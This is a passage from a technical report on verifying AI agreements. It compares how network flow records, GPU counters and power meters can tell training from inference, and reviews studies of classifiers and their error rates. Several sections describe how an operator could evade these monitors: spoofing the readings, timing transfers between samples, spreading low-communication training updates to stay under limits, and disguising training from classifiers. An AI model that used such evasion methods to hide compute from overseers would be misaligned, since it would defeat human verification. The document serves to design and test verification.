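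Each model's parameters are split across many parameter servers. When a user needs recommendations, a machine called a ranker fetches the parameters for that request from several servers at once, evaluates one or more models, and returns the ranked items. A trainer also fetches parameters, but then computes updates and pushes them back to the servers. Inference traffic therefore resembles the fetching half of training traffic.

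| | Inference (Toutiao) | Training (internal production job) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter servers | 300 | 124 |
| Workers | 124 rankers | 346 trainers |
| All machines | 424 | 470 |
| Network card | 25 Gbps | 25 Gbps |
| Operations | Fetch | Fetch and push |
| Slowest 1% of fetches take at least | 35.5 ms | 338 ms |

The two systems are nearly the same size, so a verifier could not tell from the number of machines which one is training. Their flow matrices should also have a similar shape, because in both systems workers exchange data with servers, and machines within each group have little reason to exchange data with each other. If every worker contacts every server, inference has 37,200 communicating pairs and training has 42,904.

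Message size does not help much either. Across inference and training, requests and responses range from kilobytes to megabytes. In a training workload that Huang and colleagues describe, messages average 20 kilobytes, and 99% are no larger than 50 kilobytes. A verifier who expects training to send gradients in large transfers would miss this workload, whose average message is smaller than that of the simulation benchmark Kripke (87 kilobytes). The total bytes sent between two machines over a longer time might help, but the published measurements do not include them.

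A switch might not show the individual messages anyway. ByteDance's software lets many requests to the same server share one connection and cuts large messages into fragments so it can alternate between them. It also sends regular test messages to check that the other machine still works. A record of the connection would mix all of these.

Even the strength of the bursts depends on software. When hundreds of trainers contact the same servers at once, the network can become so congested that switches signal the senders to pause. With hardware congestion control alone, the busiest trainers had about one second of such pauses in every 30. After ByteDance's engineers limited how much data each connection could have in transit, they observed no pauses. The job still trained the same model, but a classifier that relied on congestion might no longer detect it.

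These clusters are much smaller than those used for a frontier training run, and their network cards are 16 times slower than a modern 400-gigabit card. An agreement would probably permit both jobs. But they show that training need not involve an all-reduce, large transfers or a ring of machines with equal roles. A large training run could use the same design, although language-model developers rarely do this.

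### Assumptions of job reconstruction that fail

LLMPrism assumes that chips communicate only with other chips in the same job. Parameter servers that hold several models break this assumption, as do shared storage and a shared cache pool in a language-model service. In each case, LLMPrism would treat many separate tasks as one large job.

Backup systems can add further connections. ByteDance keeps copies of its parameter servers in different parts of each data center, and its software can send a request that fails repeatedly to another copy. A few redirected requests could merge two groups that otherwise operate separately, and a busy backup server's traffic could exceed any minimum byte count.

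LLMPrism also assumes that the same pairs of chips keep communicating for as long as a job runs. In a serving system, the scheduler chooses a decode machine for each request, and each token can go to different experts. A short observation window might show only some of the connections, while a longer one might connect the whole service. In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, servers also switch between prefill and decode as demand changes.

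The size rule fails in a different way. Suppose prefill machines P1 and P2 send caches to decode machines D1 and D2. At 0.33 megabytes per token, a 5,000-token prompt produces a 1.6-gigabyte cache and a 20,000-token prompt produces a 6.6-gigabyte cache. Because the transfers differ in size, LLMPrism labels the pairs as data parallelism. Its correction step then extends this label to any remaining pairs among the connected machines, so the four machines would look like four copies of one model in training.

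Expert traffic could be labeled as either pipeline or data parallelism, depending on whether the software pads the transfers. Padded transfers would look like pipeline parallelism because they all have the same size. Without padding, transfers vary in size and would look like data parallelism.

Finally, LLMPrism looks for a burst of gradients at the end of every step. Serving has no such burst, so LLMPrism would probably place step boundaries wherever requests paused. Parameter-server training has repeated rounds, but each trainer pushes its updates to the servers instead of combining them directly with the other trainers. If the trainers do not wait for each other, the job has no common step.

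### Differences that remain when the volumes match

Several other features could still separate training from inference, but only some of the evidence for them comes from measurements. The rest follows from the systems' design.

| Feature | Training | Inference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chips send and receive similar amounts; trainers push updates | Prefill machines mostly send caches; rankers mostly receive parameters | Inferred from the designs, without published byte counts |
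| Synchrony | The whole job exchanges data in the same step | Separate requests start at different times | Measured for training, inferred for inference |
| Periodicity | Bursts repeat after each step, often seconds apart | Cycles of milliseconds within irregular requests | Measured for training, inferred for inference |
| Daily demand | Steady for the length of a run | Rises and falls with the number of users | Peak hour reported for one service; steady training inferred |
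| Size of the group | Over 100,000 GPUs in the largest runs | Often a few servers per copy of the model | Reported system sizes, without a survey of operators |

Traffic direction would help most with separate prefill machines and with parameter servers. A ranker sends short requests to the parameter servers and receives parameters, while a trainer also sends updates. If the updates are about as large as the parameters, the trainer's traffic would be nearly equal in both directions. Direction would not help with expert parallelism, because in both inference and training as much data comes back as goes out.

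Whether the verifier can detect periodicity depends on how finely it can measure time. In the Mixtral example, a token takes at most 150 milliseconds to pass through 56 layers, so each layer takes less than 3 milliseconds. A counter read once per second would show this as steady traffic. The training job with eight copies sends its 3.8 gigabytes per GPU in less than a tenth of a second if its 400-gigabit card runs at full speed, and then sends few gradients for almost 30 seconds. Even coarse readings would show this contrast. It would be weaker if the training software sent gradients throughout the backward pass, or if the parameters were spread over all GPUs, which would then have to exchange them throughout the step.

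Huang and colleagues report that daily demand for the Toutiao service peaks between 21:00 and 22:00. *Prefill-as-a-Service* also describes demand that changes slowly and often periodically. None of these studies compared a day of serving with a day of training on the same network. Looking for a daily cycle would also miss some kinds of inference, because a company that uses a model to generate training data can run it at full capacity all night. Reinforcement learning combines this kind of generation with training.

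The size of the communicating group is probably the most useful feature for finding frontier language-model training. A frontier training run has to combine results across all its chips, while a service usually handles more users by adding copies of the model that do not need to exchange data with each other. ByteDance's two similar-sized systems show that this difference does not hold for every kind of AI. Shared cache pools also weaken it by connecting copies that would otherwise be separate.

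Synchrony could help in those cases. A verifier that finds 10,000 connected GPUs can check whether they all exchange data in the same rhythm or whether small groups keep their own. It can also observe what happens when a machine fails. In conventional training, the other machines soon have to stop and wait, while most of a serving system can continue. Meta's newer training software makes this failure test less reliable. Si and colleagues describe training in separate groups of about 4,000 GPUs, in which a failure stops only one group. The groups still combine their gradients at the end of every step, so the common rhythm should remain.

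ByteDance's clusters would be a good place to test these ideas, because inference and training there use the same communication software and speed of network card. Huang and colleagues published delays, processor use and signs of congestion, which were enough for improving performance. A day of flow records from both systems would show whether direction, synchrony and daily demand distinguish inference from training in practice.

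## A two-machine test of separating training from inference by bandwidth

Average traffic cannot separate training from serving in the production systems described so far, but in one small experiment traffic differed between the two by a factor of about 100,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trained and served models on two connected machines and measured how much data passed between them. They wanted to test the idea, also set out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, of restricting the links between groups of chips so that requests and answers get through quickly but gradients do not. A verifier who only watches traffic could use the same measurements.

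### Equipment, workloads and limits

The researchers used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The machines were connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. Inside a machine, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 gigabytes per second, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped training server.

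Two training jobs represented violations. One fine-tuned (trained further) the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, and the other fine-tuned a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Mixtral model. Both jobs split the parameters across all four GPUs, so the GPUs had to combine gradients and also collect parameters from each other during every forward and backward pass. For permitted use, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 answered text questions, Stable Diffusion XL generated images from captions, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos.

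A program on each machine exported the network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged about 20 readings at a time, covering five minutes. Training traffic appears as a flat line on their charts, although the actual traffic would come in short bursts near the link's full speed.

They used the charts to choose two limits for this cluster, 1 megabyte per second and 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly limit averages 0.56 megabytes per second, so it is stricter for steady traffic. The rate alert fires only if traffic is high when a sample is taken, so an operator could avoid it by sending data between samples. The hourly total would still include that data.

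The operator could also falsify the readings, because the monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivially easy to spoof. Their program monitored only the main network card and the links inside each machine, so it would have missed data sent over a management network.

### What crossed the link

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the machines |
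|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Less than images, with longer pauses |

In one chart, training is closer to 1 gigabyte per second, which gives the factor of 100,000. The higher figures would give a factor of 200,000 to 300,000.

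The limits separate every training run in the table from every inference run. But the researchers set the limits partly by eye after looking at these same runs, and did not test them on any others. There are also too few runs to give a useful detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Image generation comes close to triggering a false alarm. The service handled one request every two seconds, so its peak rate of 700 kilobytes per second is about 1.4 megabytes per request, a plausible size for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A server that made one image per second would exceed the rate limit. Even at the tested peak rate, an hour of uninterrupted generation would send 2.5 gigabytes and exceed the hourly limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limits to the number of requests and the size of the service's outputs.

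### Whether the text model ran on one machine or two

The methods section places the text model on a single machine, but one chart's caption calls the same kind of work "distributed inference". The model's size and the measured traffic make the single machine far more likely. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the 160 gigabytes of GPU memory each machine had. If the researchers had put half the layers on each machine, about 33 kilobytes would have crossed the link for every token, by the formula of Xu and colleagues. At 10 kilobytes per second, the model could then have produced only one token about every three seconds. Almost certainly, only requests, answers and routine data crossed the link.

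The training jobs spanned both machines and the text model did not, so some of the difference in bandwidth comes from placement rather than from whether the job was training or inference.

Answers averaged about 500 words, so at one request every two seconds the service would generate roughly 330 tokens per second.

| Placement of Llama 2 70B | Data one machine sends to the other |
|---|---|
| Whole model in one machine | About 10 kB/s (measured) |
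| Half the layers in each machine | About 11 MB/s (calculated) |
| Every layer split over all four GPUs | About 1.3 GB/s (calculated) |

The last figure comes from the 161 all-reduces that an 80-layer model needs for each token. Each all-reduce combines 16-kilobyte arrays, and with a ring of four GPUs each machine sends the other about 25 kilobytes, for a total of about 4 megabytes per token. Placement alone could therefore raise text inference from far below the limit to about half the level of training.

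Engineers would normally avoid the third arrangement, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, advises against it. An operator whose model fits in one machine has little reason to split it. But many production models are too large for one machine, and operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines, which requires sending KV caches between them.

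The experiment does support a narrower rule. Copies of a model must exchange data during training but not during inference, so a bandwidth limit can block training while allowing inference if the verifier applies it around groups of chips that each hold at least one complete copy. The limit would also stop inference if the groups were smaller, and it would miss training that fits inside one group if the groups were very large.

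### The spike when a model is loaded

Before a machine can answer requests, it has to load the model's weights. In the experiment, loading them caused a brief spike in traffic far above the limit, which the researchers left out of most charts. Sending the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2 70B would take about 11 seconds at the link's full speed and 39 hours at 1 megabyte per second. A verifier who strictly enforced the limit would make it impractical to start or update a service.

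Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging traffic over a longer period, allowing infrequent bursts, or sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts. That server would check that the operator is allowed to load the model before passing on the weights.

An exception for infrequent bursts would be risky, because low-communication training also sends data in infrequent bursts, each up to the size of the model. The direction of traffic helps distinguish the two, since weights travel one way when a machine loads a model, while machines in training both send and receive updates. An operator might disguise training by sending updates at one time and collecting the result at another, so the verifier should compare both directions over hours. The trusted server is safer, but it has to inspect the weights, which goes beyond traffic records.

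### The estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

Four GPUs say little about a frontier model, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.342 terabytes. They assume that each machine sends and receives this amount once per training step, and that a step takes 10 seconds:

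**training: 2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second**

For inference they take a machine with 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 tokens per second, and allow two bytes per token:

**inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second**

They round these to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, a gap of 100,000 again.

The training estimate depends on each machine holding a complete copy of the model. If each does and there are many copies, the estimate is too low, because in a ring all-reduce each machine sends nearly twice the size of the gradient and receives as much. But an ordinary server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, less than half of what the weights alone occupy. If one copy spans 32 such servers, each server combines only its own 42 gigabytes of gradients with those of the other copies. It sends about 84 gigabytes per step and receives as much,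 for a total of 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second, a sixteenth of the estimate.

The estimate leaves out the exchange of tokens between experts on different servers, which would make up some of the difference. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *X-MoE* reports that such exchanges usually took more than half the training time for a DeepSeek-style model on 64 GPUs. The training estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten or twenty, which is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

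Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* also supports the training result. It estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with ordinary gradient exchange over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Those connections send about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, several times the limit in the experiment.

The inference estimate is much less certain because its two bytes per token cover only compressed text. If the service sends each token as soon as it is ready, in a wrapper of about 250 bytes as nacicankaya assumes, the 72 GPUs would send 180 megabytes per second, and the gap between training and inference would shrink to a factor of about 1,500. Even the original 1.4 megabytes per second exceeds the experiment's limit, so a verifier would have to raise the limit for larger groups of chips.

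If a served copy of a model spans several machines, the bandwidth gap between training and inference can disappear. In ByteDance's system, the attention and expert machines exchange about 2.8 megabytes per token for Mixtral 8x22B, over a million times the two bytes in the estimate.

### How low-communication training works

An operator who knows that a verifier is watching for gradients can stop exchanging them at every step. Low-communication training lets the copies of the model drift apart for a while:

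1. Each group of chips starts from the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own data for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group works out how far its weights have moved since the start.
4. The groups average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin again.

The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It exchanges data once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of about H. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, points out that DiLoCo does not lower the peaks, because each exchange still covers the whole model. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, so one large burst becomes many small ones. It also shrinks each number from the usual 16 bits to 4 (Reddy, 2026, *A Link Budget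 for Learning*).

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the basic version on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link carried nothing most of the time, with occasional peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, instead of a continuous 2 gigabytes per second. These peaks were more than 100 times the rate limit and triggered the alert.

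The two totals probably do not cover the same amount of training. The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the ordinary job moves roughly three times that much among its four GPUs at each step, so each machine would send about 36 gigabytes per step. It would therefore send 10 terabytes in about 280 steps, fewer than the low-communication job takes before its first exchange. Over 500 steps, the ordinary job would send about 18 terabytes and the low-communication job about 16 gigabytes, so the real saving may be closer to a thousandfold than a hundredfold.

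Published techniques could reduce the traffic further. At 4 bits per number, an update to this model takes 4 gigabytes. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and the machines exchange updates every 1,000 steps, spreading the data evenly over the time between. Each machine would then send 0.4 megabytes per second, or 1.4 gigabytes per hour, which is below both limits and below the peaks of image generation. Nobody has shown that the model would still train well on this schedule, and waiting longer between exchanges tends to make the result worse. But the test shows only that the limits catch the simplest version of the method.

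### The scale these methods had reached by late 2026

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the Google team's newest version, groups of chips no longer wait for each other. At every step, a central program collects a fragment of the weights from whichever groups are ready and sends back the updated fragment. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained models.

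*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Even the lower rate is 105 megabytes per second, 100 times the limit in the two-machine experiment. But the fragments flow steadily, so a verifier who looked only for occasional large bursts could miss them.

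In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger run over the open internet, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight B200 GPUs, and they could join or leave during the run. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. The AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the Covenant model to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

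Twenty participants with eight GPUs each have 160 GPUs in total, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. As of November 2026, Reddy still describes training in a single data center as normal practice for large models.

The run's traffic is more worrying for a verifier than its size. Participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

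**72 billion / 64 × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes per update**

That averages about 1.6 megabytes per second over the whole round. At the reported upload speed of 110 megabits per second, a machine could send only about 1 gigabyte in 70 seconds, so the true average may be nearer 0.8 megabytes per second. Either way, a machine training part of a 72-billion-parameter model sent data at roughly the image generator's peak rate, so the 100,000-fold gap between training and inference had almost closed.

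The two limits would probably still have caught this run. Sending 1 to 2 gigabytes per round exceeds the hourly limit, and each participant also downloaded the others' updates, which amount to several times more data. With 100 steps between exchanges, as in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a 10-billion-parameter model, the data sent would fall below 2 gigabytes per hour. The verifier would then have to rely on the data received. Lidin and colleagues note that such infrequent exchanges worsen the model, so an operator would have to accept lower quality to conceal the training.

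### Workloads the experiment left out

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cluster was far from a working data center. The experiment did not include a model served across many machines or stored KV caches. They identify production serving as a major unknown, since a single common service with heavy internal traffic would undermine the method. The systems at ByteDance and Moonshot AI suggest that such services already exist.

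The test also did not cover scientific computing. The climate model ICON would probably exceed the limits easily. By the earlier estimate of its border exchange, each GPU sends about 5 megabytes per second for every physical quantity, and the model tracks several. A permitted climate simulation across many machines would then set off the same alert as a training run. The limit detects any machines that work closely together, so the verifier would need flow sizes and timing to tell which kind of job caused the alert. Experiments by AI developers are another gap. They take up a significant share of the developers' chips and may resemble neither a final training run nor a service.

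Training only part of a model could keep traffic below both limits. In a method called LoRA, engineers freeze the existing weights and train a small set of additional ones. If these amount to 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, their gradients take up 160 megabytes. Two machines that each hold the whole model and exchange these gradients after every 10-second step would send about 16 megabytes per second, enough to trigger the alert. If they exchanged updates only every 500 steps, the average would fall to 32 kilobytes per second, about three times the text service's traffic and far below both limits. Engineers mostly use LoRA to adapt finished models, so an agreement might permit such jobs. The researchers want to know whether similar methods could train a new model from scratch.

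Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of the work is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that the chips generating attempts could therefore keep running under tight communication limits. These chips need new weights regularly, and at 1 megabyte per second each delivery of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours. Without a hard cap, a delivery would look like an ordinary model load, which the verifier may have agreed to ignore. Counting how often machines load new weights might help, although inference services also receive updated models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not run any reinforcement learning and warn that their limits may not work against it.

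## Classifiers that read chip counters and power instead of traffic

Researchers have tested classifiers that read counters built into each chip or the electrical power the chip draws, and measured how often they confuse training, inference and other computing when all three run on the same equipment. None of the network studies described so far measured this. These classifiers' error rates provide a comparison for any future network classifier, and some of their failures would probably affect one too.

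### Nine counters, read once a second

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used NVIDIA's management software to take readings from recent NVIDIA GPUs once a second. They recorded how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data entered and left the GPU over its connection to the server. The readings contain no part of the model or its data, and collecting them does not slow the job.

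The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop to servers with eight data-center GPUs:

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image models, language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image classification, speech recognition |
| Not AI | 185 | Fourier transforms, particle simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video, idle GPUs |

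The paper reports 19 distinct non-AI workloads in its text and 16 in a table, and neither number is consistent with its stated total of 162 workloads of all kinds. Either number is small for a class that ranges from climate models to video editing, and only 65 of the non-AI runs were scientific computing.

The classifier divides each run into 30-second windows and computes 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest then decides whether the GPU is training. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If a verifier acted on every window, that false-alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms a day from one GPU.

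Rahman and Tajdari put all windows from a run in either the training data or the test data, never both, which avoided the problem that probably inflated the MIT result. Another run of the same program could still appear in the training data, so they also left one ordinary workload at a time out of training. Accuracy then averaged 97.6%, so the result depends little on having seen the program before. The inference runs leave a larger gap because they did not include a service handling many users at once, which is the permitted work a verifier would meet most often.

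### Power measured at one GPU

Software under the operator's control reports the chip counters, so the operator could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

The 930 recordings cover 17 open language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of a step, when the GPU writes new parameter values. Memory speed limits this work, so the GPU briefly draws less power. Accuracy was still about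 95% with only one reading in 256, so a slower sensor would have worked nearly as well.

The "inference" class here covers only prompt processing, not the generation of an answer. The "non-AI" class covers only short routines, such as sorting or matrix multiplication, repeated in a loop, whereas a complete scientific program moves between phases. In *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on supercomputers, one such program, LSMS, stayed near idle power most of the time on an AMD GPU, with rare high spikes, while language-model inference on the same GPU produced spikes throughout. That difference is encouraging, but it comes from one program and one model.

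The 97% result did not carry over when Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on another H200 dataset from the same hosting company, recorded with a much smaller language model and a slower recording device. The classifier trained only on ordinary jobs completely missed one hidden training run. The other, also trained on disguised jobs, caught that run but flagged all the permitted prompt processing as training. A verifier could not have predicted from the original scores which of these failures to expect.

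Kimpson instead proposes recording the work that the operator declares and flagging anything that does not resemble it. The verifier needs no examples of training to build such a monitor. In the test, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was generating text for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest, so the false alarm rate during generation could be as high as six an hour.

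The monitor also needs good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss undeclared work without any warning, so the verifier has to supervise the recording. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

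A verifier could apply the same method to flow records by recording the traffic of each declared service and investigating departures from it. The verifier would then not need labeled traffic from frontier training runs, which is hard to get. But the recordings would have to cover every way a service varies, and prompt length alone changed one model's cache traffic by a factor of twelve.

### Disguised training

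Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. After training on a disguise, the classifier detected 100% of later examples. In a more useful test, which left one family at a time out of training, the average detection rate was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. Detection rates for those disguises alone ranged from 43% to 87%. Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to detect, with rates of 99.6% or more.

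Gargiulo and Kulp had a similar result. Their classifier detected training at least 99% of the time under three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the time under a fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it would cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so it could still cause false alarms on other recordings. In the cases they report, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

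A network classifier needs the same kind of test, using whole families of disguise it hasn't seen and some designed by people who know how it works. Its detection rate would probably fall further. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical limit on disguise. Network traffic has no comparable limit, because low-communication training can cut the exchanges between groups of chips about a thousandfold.

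The limit is loose because a power meter does not count operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and other conditions that a meter cannot detect. They measured NVIDIA A100 GPUs and assumed that the verifier had confirmed the declared work and its number format. Even then, hidden work could amount to at least 41% of the machine's capacity without raising total energy use above what the declared work alone might use. Their upper bound was 116%, which is possible because some number formats run faster than the declared one. Further conditions, such as knowing the clock speed and rerunning the declared work, lowered the bound to 5.9%, but nobody can yet meet all of them in practice.

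### Unfamiliar hardware

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one data-center GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. When they trained it on a consumer GPU, accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%. Training on eight GPU models and testing on the ninth gave 99.4% to 100% accuracy, so more varied training data prevented most of the loss.

That last test is easier than a real inspection because the ninth GPU ran many of the same programs as the other eight, and NVIDIA made all nine. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers failed in Kimpson's retest, which used the same type of GPU but a different workload and different recording equipment.

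The variety is harder to collect for network data. Researchers can rent eight kinds of GPU, but for eight kinds of cluster they would need different switches, server sizes and ways of dividing the model. Which traffic is visible also depends on the hardware, whereas researchers can read a GPU's power in any kind of rack.

### One meter for a whole data center

A verifier might have only one power meter for a whole building, which adds up the power of all jobs, much as a counter on a shared link adds up their bytes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a large training run would still stand out in that total. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. The main job used 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the permitted case, the main job was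 inference instead of training.

In synchronized training, all the chips calculate at high power and then draw about 30% less while they exchange gradients. The simulated runs repeat this cycle about once a second, but the speed drifts, as it does in real runs when a machine overheats or a link is congested. The detection method follows the drifting rhythm:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
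2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies, between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps.
4. It raises an alarm if the best path scores higher than 99% of the simulated permitted cases.

**score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames**

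Strength is the logarithm of the variation at the chosen frequency relative to the frame's median, and a jump to the next frequency counts as 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected 96% to 100% of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. With moderate drift, the detection rate of a simpler test for one fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23%. A network classifier that looks for regular bursts should therefore also allow the interval between them to change.

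The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the rate of Alibaba's network counters, detection fell to 33%. A more basic limit is that the method assumes short training steps. Alibaba reports a typical step of about 30 seconds, or 0.03 cycles per second, which is far below the range the method searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but their 96% result applies only to runs with a cycle of roughly one second.

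Longer observation made disguised training runs easier to detect. The most effective of eight disguises hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. A verifier with flow records could also pool evidence over days, since a frontier training run lasts weeks or months.

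However, a regular rhythm does not prove that a load is training. In further simulations, classifiers flagged at least 97% of the examples of five other loads, including inference on requests that arrived at regular intervals and a non-AI program with a similar cycle. Traffic bursts would be just as ambiguous. Small permitted training runs also have a rhythm, and the meter cannot show how many chips produce it.

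*Catch Me If You Can*, by Copos and Peisert, tests how well programs can be recognized when several share a power meter. They recorded the power of a rack of 36 machines while it ran one scientific benchmark at a time, then added recordings together to imitate several programs running at once. Average accuracy fell as they added programs, mostly because of false positives, but the programs that used the most power remained recognizable. One still had a precision and detection rate of about 93% when combined with ten others.

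Byte totals on a shared link should behave similarly, with large jobs standing out and small ones hard to tell apart. Flow records avoid much of this difficulty because a verifier can often use them to separate the jobs before classifying them. This is impossible with a single power reading.

### What each signal shows

| | Flow records | Chip counters | Power meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips work together | Shown if their traffic crosses a monitored switch | Not shown directly | Not shown, though a shared rhythm is a clue |
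| Training inside one server or rack | Often missing | Shown | Shown |
| Low-communication training | Little traffic between exchanges | Each chip still trains at every step | Each group still trains, but rhythms may differ |
| Protection against false readings | Verifier's own network taps | Tamper-resistant chips, not yet available | Verifier's own meter |

The entries for low-communication training are inferred from how the method works, because none of the power or counter studies tested it across several machines. If the entries are right, chip counters would help most where network records are weakest, while flow records would show how far the cluster extends.

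In one test, Rahman and Tajdari found that power measured at the wall outlet exposed activity in a computer's main processor that the GPU's counters had missed. Over 49 runs on a desktop computer, the machine drew 68 to 80 watts beyond what the GPU reported for ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts beyond it for some disguised jobs, which kept the main processor busy.

### Whether two classifiers would make the same mistakes

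*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats network taps and external sensors as separate layers of verification. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two fail on the same jobs. Suppose that a traffic classifier and a power classifier each have a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%:

| Rule | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either flags the job | 99.75% detected, 5.9% false alarms | 95% detected, 3% false alarms |
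| Alarm only if both flag it | 90.25% detected, 0.09% false alarms | 95% detected, 3% false alarms |

Designers of network intrusion detection systems face the same choice. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) explains that raising an alarm when either of two detectors reports an attack may catch more attacks but adds false alarms. Running one detector after the other can reduce false alarms or catch more attacks, depending on the order.

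Classifiers that use different instruments can still make the same errors, so a verifier should not assume their errors are independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Traffic and power are also physically linked. When chips exchange gradients, traffic rises in a burst and power dips because the chips are waiting. Both classifiers could mislabel a service that processes large batches of prompts at regular intervals as training, and both could miss training that has no clear rhythm.

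Classifiers that read chip counters or power should share fewer of their other errors with classifiers that read traffic. A service that loads stored KV caches can produce traffic as heavy as training does, but its GPUs would often be waiting for data, and their counters would show that. Low-communication training produces little traffic but keeps its chips busy.

A verifier could also check the two signals against each other. If the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together while the operator's flow records show no matching bursts, the verifier would have reason to suspect the records are incomplete.

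None of these studies recorded network traffic and power from the same jobs, so it is unknown how often traffic and power classifiers make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to run both on the same labeled jobs and count the shared mistakes. If each classifier wrongly flagged 3% of 1,000 permitted jobs, they would share about one false alarm if their errors were independent and 30 if they were identical.

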